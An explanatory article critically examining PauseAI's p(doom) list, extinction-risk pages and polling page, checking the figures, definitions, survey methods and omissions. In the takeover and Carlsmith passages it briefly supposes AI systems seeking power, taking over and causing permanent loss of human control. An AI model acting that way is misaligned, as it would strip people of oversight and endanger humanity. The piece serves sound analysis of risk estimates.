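# PauseAI's website resources: the p(doom) list, the risk pages and the polling page

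## What the PauseAI pages contain and how they are made

PauseAI is a campaign group that wants an international pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch database engineer and entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he had been reading about AI safety for several years. PauseAI's *About Us* page says he put his job on hold because of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The group began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now has chapters in more than a dozen countries. A Dutch foundation, PauseAI Global, runs the website. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership (da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*), so the website's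 claims should not be attributed to it.

PauseAI's reference pages serve two aims set out in the foundation's policy plan for 2026, which is in its *Legal Information*. The group wants to inform the public, partly by writing articles, and to teach its volunteers to be more effective advocates. Its guide for members lists the pages on AI risk under "Educational resources", next to instructions for handing out flyers and lobbying legislators. Volunteers at street stalls can use the figures and quotations on these pages. PauseAI campaigns openly, and its page of p(doom) values ends with an invitation to join. Its interest in persuading readers is a reason to check the linked original sources, but doesn't show whether any particular figure is right.

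### The p(doom) list, the risk pages and the polling page

P(doom), the best-known term on the site, is a person's stated probability that AI will lead to a catastrophic outcome, often but not always human extinction. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* collects these estimates. In May 2026 it had 31 entries, ordered from highest to lowest. Twenty-two were individuals, including company heads, AI researchers, bloggers and Meindertsma himself. Four were groups that had answered surveys or taken part in forecasting studies. The other five were physical dangers included for comparison: Russian roulette with one trigger pull and with ten, a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping, and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Each percentage links to its source, and a few entries have a short note, such as a warning that the survey of AI engineers may have used a flawed method.

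The central risk page, PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, opens with a survey figure of 14% and quotations from scientists and executives. It then argues that people do not know how to give a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks) goals that are safe for humanity. Shorter pages cover how an AI takeover might happen, concrete scenarios, cybersecurity and how soon superintelligence might arrive, and respond to sceptics.

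PauseAI's polling page summarises each survey in a line or two, listing the group that answered, the organisation behind the survey and the main percentages. Surveys of AI researchers come first, then public opinion on catastrophic risk, then public opinion on regulation, which takes up the most space. Most of the polls are American or British, with a few from Germany, the Netherlands and Australia.

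The three groups share evidence, and some pages link to others. The extinction page links to the polling page for more surveys and to a separate page of quotations for more warnings. The polling page has results from the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, a project that asks AI researchers for forecasts. The 14% at the top of the extinction page matches the 2022 result, and the p(doom) list gives a 2023 mean for machine learning researchers. The similar numbers on all three pages probably come from the same series of surveys.

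### Who writes and changes the pages

PauseAI keeps its website's source files in public on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. An older version of PauseAI's instructions there describes how to add an article. A contributor writes the article as a plain text file, makes a "fork" (a personal copy of the site's files) and opens a "pull request" (a request for the maintainers to accept the change). Once a maintainer merges the request, the article goes online automatically. The instructions recommend but don't require a title, a date and a description, and they include no step for checking facts or sources.

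Much therefore depends on who reviews a change. PauseAI says that it "consists almost exclusively of volunteers", with a communations team responsible for what appears on the website and a software team that maintains it. Its advertisement for software volunteers asks for two to five hours a week, promises to "validate choices in review" and welcomes the use of language models to speed up development. This is ordinary practice for open-source software, and it helps a reference work because anyone who finds a mistake can propose a correction. But it is much less rigorous than the checking that a journal or a statistical office would do. Publishing the source files also doesn't by itself give permission to reprint them, so anyone who wants to copy a page at length should read the repository's licence first.

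A page can change on any day. When someone proposes an edit, the hosting service makes a preview build, which is a test copy of the site at its own address with the edit applied. These copies look like the real site and can stay online for years. In one from November 2024 or earlier, the p(doom) list starts with the lowest estimate, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. By May 2026, the published list started with the highest. Preview builds are useful evidence of how a page developed, but they may contain text that PauseAI never published.

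Translations can fall behind in the same way. The French group Pause IA publishes its own version of the list, *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*. It runs from lowest to highest and has 23 of the 26 estimates in the English list of May 2026. It leaves out those of the investor Reid Hoffman, the statistician Nate Silver and the Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque, as well as all the physical dangers.

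The French page's wording also differs from the English, which matters more than the three missing names. Its title calls the list a ranking of scientists, although the list includes Elon Musk and Lina Khan, a lawyer and former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. The English page warns that people often give no time horizon (the period that a forecast covers), but the French page says instead that opinions differ about the likely date of a catastrophe. French readers are therefore not warned that a percentage is incomplete without a period, which is a separate problem from disagreement about dates, since forecasters can disagree and still be clear.

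### The term p(doom) and its return to the news

The "p" in p(doom) stands for probability. The earliest known use of the term seems to be a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much early debate about AI risk. For years the term was shorthand among the site's readers and some AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public. That December the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic", a phrase that *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes.

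On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in a public post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

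Explanations of the term followed within a day, and attacks on it within about a week. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, objected that nobody has a formula for such odds, and that a percentage makes a subjective hunch look objective. Wright also saw some truth in the suspicion that talk of doom serves as marketing for the companies, but quoted an Anthropic researcher, Drake Thomas, who insisted that staff there are simply scared. Shendruk compared p(doom) with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of safety records, while no such record exists for human extinction. Hinton, whose own estimate is on PauseAI's list, largely agrees. In a remark to CNN that appears in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Hinton said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

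These objections are sound but limited. A p(doom) is a person's opinion, and averaging many of them does not produce a measurement. The objections are weaker against the idea of listing p(doom)s. Hubinger's view of the risk is of some public interest because of Hubinger's job, and a list can report it accurately or inaccurately whether or not the view is well founded.

### What a bare percentage leaves open

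A larger problem for anyone using a list is that two people can give the same number and mean different things by it, because a percentage alone doesn't specify the outcome, the timeframe or any conditions.

PauseAI defines "doom" in the introduction to its list as "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". It says people most often mean AI taking over from humanity, but the word can also cover a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, a social collapse after a cyberattack, or a nuclear war that AI sets off. PauseAI describes the same list more narrowly in a site index from a preview build, as showing how likely researchers think AI is to cause human extinction. A war that killed a third of humanity would fit the definition in the introduction but not the description in the index.

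Wright set Hubinger's new estimate of "more than 10%" beside an earlier one of about 80%. Hubinger could hold both views at once despite the gap, because the estimates are for different things. The earlier one was for "existential risk from AI", which includes disasters that leave people alive, and Wright gives no deadline for it. The new one is for the death of every human within ten years.

The deadline alone can change a figure a lot. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is a steady 1% a year would put it at just under 10% over ten years and about 52% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. Deadlines also get changed in retelling. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's words "within the next decade" and a few lines later restated them as "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. PauseAI's introduction says that a missing time horizon makes comparison "a bit difficult", which understates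 the problem.

Then there is the condition. Some people estimate the chance of doom outright, and others the chance of doom if someone builds a superintelligence. The second kind of estimate is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another happens. If doom can come only from a superintelligence, the two are related by a simple product:

P(doom) = P(doom, given that someone builds it) × P(someone builds it)

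A list compiled by AI Impacts includes both an unconditional and a conditional estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 10%. Ord also gave a 20% chance that humanity would not survive in charge of its future if something more intelligent than humans came into being this century. The wording and dates do not match exactly, but the two figures are consistent if the chance of creating such a thing is about one half, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Quoting only the 20% without its condition would make Ord sound twice as worried. AI Impacts avoids this by writing out the outcome beside each number, with the date and the condition where the person gave them. PauseAI's list mostly has a name, a job and a percentage.

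PauseAI's other pages have the same problem. PauseAI presents the 14% on its extinction page as the chance of a very bad outcome "once we build a superintelligent AI", but on its polling page it gives 14% for the 2022 survey without that condition. These are quite different claims to a reader who doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence soon.

### Mean and median

A figure for a group can be a mean or a median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, or halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of them. If ten people gave their p(doom) as 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 79 per cent, the answers would add up to 140, so the mean would be 14 per cent. The median would be 5 per cent, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 5.

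Only three of the ten people gave an answer above the mean, and one of them accounts for more than half of the total. If that person had said 29 instead of 79, the mean would have dropped to 9 and the median would have stayed at 5. The median is closer to what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean reflects the fact that a few people are very worried, which may be useful to know when the subject is a disaster. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only one can mistake it for the other. The invented answers have the same mean and median as PauseAI reports for the 2022 survey of AI researchers, 14% and 5%. The polling page has both numbers. The extinction page has only the 14%, under the words "AI researchers on average believe", which many people would read as describing the typical researcher.

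### Who refers to the pages

A few other sites send readers to PauseAI. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* compares estimates of AI risk with the risk thresholds of industries such as dam building, and names PauseAI and Wikipedia as sources of compiled p(doom) figures. *About P(doom) calculator*, a page on a site where readers can calculate their own p(doom), links to PauseAI and describes the campaign but does not mention the list. The French translation is also a form of reuse, but by a sister organisation.

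That is too little to call the pages widely cited. In the September 2026 coverage, Wright linked to the original posts and interviews for individual estimates. After Hubinger's post went viral, the software developer Armin Ronacher looked up other people's numbers on Wikipedia (Ronacher, 2026, *P(doom)*).

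## Checking the p(doom) list

The first person on PauseAI's list is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and the last is Yann LeCun, one of three researchers often called the godfathers of AI. Yampolskiy told a conference in December 2025 that p(doom) is close to 100%, according to The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025). LeCun has put it below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping everyone out. The other 20 people fall in between, nearly all at 10% or more.

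The five physical dangers let readers compare the percentages with familiar risks. Pulling the trigger once in Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, has a 1 in 6 chance of being fatal, or about 17%. PauseAI lists it between Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Lina Khan. Ten pulls, with a spin of the cylinder before each, come to 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%, which is listed between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes the estimates look firmer than they are. The estimates are opinions, whereas the odds in Russian roulette follow from how a revolver is built and the risk of a shark attack comes from counting attacks. The roulette, BASE jumping and shark entries also cover a fixed number of trigger pulls or a fixed year, while many of the p(doom) entries give no period.

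### How to check an entry

Anyone citing a percentage from the list should open the linked source, note the date, outcome, time horizon and any condition, and cite the source's figure rather than the list's. Four entries show how much difference this can make.

Paul Christiano, who used to run safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, published separate figures for separate outcomes in April 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks them down. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, including 7 points for takeovers by smarter systems that the first AIs build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, with 11 points for takeover and 9 for other causes, such as a more destructive war. He gave a 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future in those ten years, made up of the 22 points for takeover,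 the 9 for deaths from other causes and 15 for other ways of ruining the future.

PauseAI lists Christiano among the entries at about 50%, so it seems to use the last figure. A reader could mistake this for a chance of extinction, but it is more than double Christiano's estimate of the chance that most people die, and by "most" Christiano only meant more than half. Christiano also asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and admitted to saying 33% on some days and 66% on others.

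Yoshua Bengio's 20% dates from July 2023 and is for AI that "turns out catastrophic", which is broader than extinction. Bengio explained some of the inputs to an Australian radio programme: a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a more than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn it against humanity on a large scale, and perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. If all three were 50%, the result would be 12.5%, so the middle figure has to be about 80% to reach 20%. The estimate depends on a guess about when human-level AI will arrive, and that guess is more than three years old.

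In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton gave two figures for the existential threat. He said his own view was more than 50%, but that 10 to 20% was plausible after allowing for the opinions of everyone he knew. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page for readers of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the first figure. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives only the second. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford, 2026). According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report of the same interview, Hinton called an estimate of 1% silly. He also said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it may be ten or less.

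Holden Karnofsky's 10–90% is the range of views he found reasonable, not his own estimate. In August 2022 Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote about a scenario in which someone develops transformative AI very soon. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%. He came closer to giving his own number in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, where he put roughly even odds on things going well even if humanity stays reckless.

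Ranges are also hard to rank, because a ranking needs a single number. Karnofsky and the alignment researcher Jan Leike both gave 10–90%, and the list places them next to Emad Mostaque's 50% and Christiano's "about 50%". This is presumably because the midpoint of their range is 50%, though neither Karnofsky nor Leike gave that figure.

Here are the same checks for some of the other people. The figures come mostly from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* and statements linked in Wikipedia's table.

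| Person | Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Close to 100% | 2022 | AI "killing literally everyone" |
| Dan Hendrycks | Over 80% | 2023 | Not defined; about 20% two years earlier |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70%, later 70–80% | 2023, 2025 | "AI doom", not defined |
| Emad Mostaque | 50% | 2024 | AI wipes everyone out, over an "undefined time period" |
| Jan Leike | 10–90% | 2023 | Agreed to a range that an interviewer proposed |
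| Eli Lifland | 35% | 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI this century |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Vitalik Buterin | 12% | 2025 | Doom; at least 9% for extinction by 2050 |

PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is listed at about 40%, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His estimate is unusual because it already includes a good chance that a campaign like his own succeeds, and it would presumably be much higher without that chance. Pause IA mistranslated the note into French, making the remaining 60% a group of people who think that "we can pause".

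### What PauseAI has changed

Three preview builds, which may include unpublished drafts, show earlier versions of the list. The build numbers show their order but not their dates. In build 79, PauseAI described Hinton's figure as the "chance of extinction in the next 30 years if unregulated". In build 150, the wording was "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". By build 180, which dates from November 2024 or earlier, PauseAI had replaced this with a note that Hinton had recently said "Kinda 50-50" on good outcomes for humanity and had earlier mentioned 10%.

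That note was still there in May 2026, when "recently" was at least 18 months out of date. It is also the least useful of the three, because it leaves out the outcome, period and condition that the first one gave. A 50-50 chance of a good outcome is also not a 50% chance of extinction, since people would survive many bad outcomes. Leaving out the period matters especially for Hinton, who now talks about a much shorter one. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about three times the yearly risk of 10% over 30 years.

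Two other people's entries lost their qualifiers. Build 79 had a note that Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, "specifically means AI takeover", but the note was gone by build 150. Christiano's row originally stood next to Khan's, with a note that "cumulative risks go to 50%" on reaching human-level AI. By build 180 PauseAI had deleted the note, replaced his figure with a higher one and moved the row up next to Karnofsky's. The same build added an instruction to press a percentage to open its source, which made the missing details easier to find, but few readers will look for a qualifier they don't know exists.

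Some edits were improvements. PauseAI changed Leike and Kokotajlo to former OpenAI staff when they left, and added the superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. But PauseAI seems to have stopped maintaining older rows. In May 2026 it still listed LeCun as someone who "works at Meta", Khan as "head of FTC" and Christiano as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, though all three had left. Karnofsky's and Leike's descriptions are accurate but leave out that both now work at Anthropic, which a reader weighing their interests would want to know.

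PauseAI switched the list from lowest-first to highest-first some time after build 180. The reordering changed none of the figures, but the top of the list now looks much more alarming.

### Who is missing

A campaign group could slant a list like this just by choosing whom to leave out. Comparing the list with Wikipedia's table, as it stood in December 2026, is a rough test for this. The comparison below is a new count, not a published finding.

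Wikipedia's list has 39 people, including 18 of the 22 on PauseAI's. The other 21 include the investor Marc Andreessen, at 0%, and the software engineer Grady Booch, at about 0%. Booch compared the chance to that of all the oxygen in a room moving into one corner. Four others, the researchers Andrew Critch, David Duvenaud, Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark, are at 85% or above.

By their own estimates, seven of the 22 people on PauseAI's list (32%) put p(doom) at 50% or more, as do 13 of the 39 on Wikipedia's (33%). The lists differ at the low end, where only two of PauseAI's 22 (9%), LeCun and Nate Silver, are at 10% or less, compared with 11 of Wikipedia's 39 (28%). Leaving out the four Wikipedia figures that date from after May 2026 barely changes these shares.

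PauseAI's list therefore has too few optimists, at least by Wikipedia's standard, and about the expected number of pessimists. Low estimates were easy to find. AI Impacts' list, last edited in December 2023, already included James Fodor at 0.05% and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2%. But PauseAI's list also omits Tegmark and Leahy, whom a compiler looking only for frightening numbers would probably have included. Neglect seems more likely than a deliberate slant, though it misleads readers in the same direction.

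Wikipedia's table isn't a fair sample of experts either. It includes a live streamer and two technology journalists, and like every list of this kind, it can only include people who were willing to give a number. Someone who thinks the question is silly will usually decline to answer. Suppose that 20 researchers out of 100 state a p(doom), averaging 30%, and that the 80 who stay silent would have said 2%. The list would show an average of 30%, when the average for all 100 is 7.6%. The bias can also run the other way, since some very worried people dislike p(doom) too and refuse to give one.

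Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the bias is mostly upwards. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. This is plausible, but they don't measure how large the effect is.

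### Forecasts with a fixed outcome and date

The superforecasters rank 29th of 31 on the list, just below BASE jumping, but their estimate is one of the best defined. It comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to Shendruk, 169 people took part. They spent months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

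PauseAI's note on this row also gives the experts' 3%, along with their 12% for an AI catastrophe, so readers can see the disagreement. The experts in the tournament were asked about a defined outcome by a defined date, and their median estimate was lower than the figure from almost every named person on the list. But the tournament took place before the release of GPT-4, so its results may not reflect what the same people believe now.

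Harford describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose forecasters are AI systems. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Extinction would kill far more than a billion people, so their chance of extinction by 2050 must also be under 5%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least twice that, even though it covers a worse outcome and an earlier date. Differences in definition can't explain this gap, so one side must be badly wrong. The project also forecasts smaller losses of life and money, so it can build a track record, but so far there is little reason to trust an AI system's forecast of a catastrophe more than a person's.

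### Do the figures tell anyone anything?

Most of the published criticism is of p(doom) in general. It would apply equally to Wikipedia's table, and editing PauseAI's list would not resolve it. The missing qualifiers, outdated job titles and shortage of low estimates are faults of PauseAI's list in particular, and an editor could fix them in an afternoon.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case. Like Shendruk, they point out that there is no record of past cases to estimate from. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact from physics and from thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and a good record on other questions doesn't show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true odds of everything, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would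 take around a hundred million forecasts to show which was better, so a forecaster who always exaggerates tiny risks could have an excellent record.

Shendruk more bluntly calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in September 2026 that Hinton's 10–20% was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Huang also called predictions of doom hurtful. Hinton answered in October that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The bus comparison is a good reason to take a 10% risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 10%.

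It isn't quite true that the numbers have no reasoning behind them. Bengio's has some, and AI Impacts reproduces a fuller example by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied six probabilities to estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The six are, in order, that powerful planning systems become feasible, that there are strong incentives to build them, that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, that some seek power and do great damage, that this grows until humanity permanently loses control, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Each factor is still a judgement, and Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%, but a critic can see which step to dispute. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction,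 but "calculate" overstates how most of the entries on PauseAI's list were produced.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with their view that such risks can't be estimated. They reply in advance that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't follow from anything about forecasting.

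Another defence is that a rough number is enough for some purposes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) is very unsure how large the risk is, but notes that cutting it by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* similarly argues that even a 5% chance that AI kills everyone is an emergency. But it criticises p(doom) because one number can't distinguish people who think a catastrophe is unavoidable from people who think humanity could prevent it but won't.

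PauseAI concedes part of the criticism by warning about definitions and time horizons, but its page still ranks people by percentage. Older versions of the page ended by inviting readers to work out their own p(doom) with an app. The current page instead ends by saying, "However high your p(doom) is, you probably agree" that AI companies should not be allowed to gamble with humanity's future. LeCun presumably doesn't agree that they are gambling. For someone at 0.01%, the case for a pause depends on its downsides, including any medicines or scientific advances it delayed, and on whether it would reduce the risk at all. If a pause were right at any p(doom), the argument for it wouldn't depend on whether the 31 figures listed on the page were accurate.

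## Checking the surveys and opinion polls

A copy of PauseAI's polling page from 1 January 2026 has 17 entries: three surveys of AI researchers, one of computer science professors and 13 polls of the public. Each of the extinction figures from AI Impacts is accurate, but PauseAI took them from different questions in different years, which makes a fall in the researchers' estimates look like a rise.

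### The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the pool to five conferences and a journal. It reports on its wiki that 18,459 of the email addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

Both surveys had a general question about the long-run effects of AI. Respondents were to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also put more direct questions about extinction to randomly chosen groups. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the results:

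| Question | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 mean | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming such machines exist | 14% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| "Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% |
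| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | Not asked | 14.4% | 5% |

PauseAI quotes the general question for 2022. The average it gives for 2023, "between 14 and 19.4%, depending on how the question is phrased", covers only the three direct questions. The general question had a mean of 9% that year, so the full range is 9 to 19.4%. PauseAI gives no medians for 2023.

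The mean answer to the general question fell by more than a third, and answers to the two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both years were about the same, although comparing the two entries would suggest that researchers had become more worried. The headline figure of 14% on PauseAI's extinction page is out of date, since the figure for the same question was 9% a year later. The page also ties the 14% to superintelligence, but the machines described in the survey only had to outperform human workers.

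The 19.4% also has a weakness. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, which includes it. Yet in both years, people gave higher answers when the question mentioned losing control. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 2023 groups had 661 and 1,321 people. The difference looks like a wording effect, meaning it comes from how the question was phrased. Perhaps naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine.

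PauseAI also says that 86% of researchers in 2023 thought the control problem was important. According to Grace and colleagues, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, so about 32% must have considered it important but given it a lower rating.

PauseAI leaves out an AI Impacts survey result that bears directly on its campaign. AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

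### Do the surveys represent AI researchers?

Since 85% of the people contacted in 2023 didn't reply, worried researchers could be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, gives several reasons to doubt that this affected the results much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates of the risk, so that bias would lower the survey's overall estimate.

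Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so committed campaigners can't explain the median for the whole sample. The evidence is weaker for the means, which a few very worried people could raise, and PauseAI mostly quotes means.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven said the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether researchers consider existential risk a concern.

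Grace and colleagues also say that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting such things, and the survey answers are inconsistent. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but it gave the same chance of every *occupation* being automated only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. The surveys are therefore poor evidence of how likely extinction is, though they are good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously.

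A larger survey had more positive results. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two about equal and 9% saw more risks. Karanam looked at what the same researchers said worried them about AI, and concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk was not a major concern. The January 2026 copy of PauseAI's polling page doesn't include these results, although they were already out.

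The UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison because it ran the other survey. The two surveys also conflict less than they seem to. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, but nearly half of that group still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm, worry mostly about misinformation, and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction.

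### Newer and smaller expert surveys

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, since the 2023 survey had 2,778. According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, the median researcher's estimate of the risk doubled to 10%. But one of the 2023 questions already had a median of 10%, so anyone citing the increase should first check that both figures come from the same question.

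The results of the 2024 survey weren't out in January 2026, so their absence from the page then doesn't show that PauseAI was being selective. The page should now include them, and they would strengthen PauseAI's case.

The Forecasting Research Institute's recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median forecasts of 62% from experts and 70% from superforecasters for an AI-driven harm by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. These figures would be easy to misuse as p(doom)s, which are for far worse outcomes.

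PauseAI's figures for AI safety researchers come from a 2021 survey of 44 people. The median estimate of existential risk was 20% from too little technical research and 30% from AI systems not doing what their operators intended. PauseAI warns that the answers ranged from about 1% to 99%, but doesn't say how few people answered. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates on similar questions. Many people go into AI safety because they think the risk is high, so their answers don't represent the views of AI researchers in general.

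A 2024 preview build of the polling page, PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, also included a survey of AI engineers and startup founders. More than 60% of respondents put p(doom) above 25%. The survey was no longer on the page by January 2026, but the p(doom) list still included it in May, with the warning about its method. If the method is too weak for the polling page, it is hard to see why the result belongs on the list.

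### How to check a public poll

PauseAI's labels don't always make clear who commissioned a poll and who ran it, which are the first things to find out. One entry reads "US citizens, YouGov: 72% want AI to slow down, 8% want to speed up." The numbers match a 2023 poll that YouGov, a polling company, ran for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on AI. PauseAI labels a different poll "AIPI", the institute's initials, so a reader could take the two for independent sources.

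A campaign group can commission a good poll, but a client usually has a say in the questions and can choose which answers to publicise, so it helps to know who commissioned a poll. Several other polls on the page come from groups with a position on AI risk, including the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

The next step is to read the full question and any introduction to it, and to check how many people were neutral or unsure. If 60% support a measure, it matters whether 40% oppose it or only 15% do. PauseAI gives both figures for some polls, such as 49% support and 20% opposition for a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI. For the Sentience Institute's poll, it gives four figures for support, from 62.9% to 71.3%, but no figures for opposition.

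Last, it helps to check the date, the country and whether the poll covered all adults or only registered voters. Opinion about a technology that changes this fast can go out of date within a year. None of the public polls on the page has a date beside it, so a reader has to open each link to find out how old a result is.

### Support for a pause in 2023

In April 2023, soon after the open letter, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans about a pause on some kinds of AI research. It estimated from 2,444 responses that 51% of adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. YouGov had recently asked a similar question in three ways and found 58–61% in support and 19–23% against.

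Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain why its results differed from YouGov's. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, whereas one of YouGov's versions said more than 1,000 had signed. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of YouGov's versions also gave the opposing view and still got 60% support and 21% opposition.

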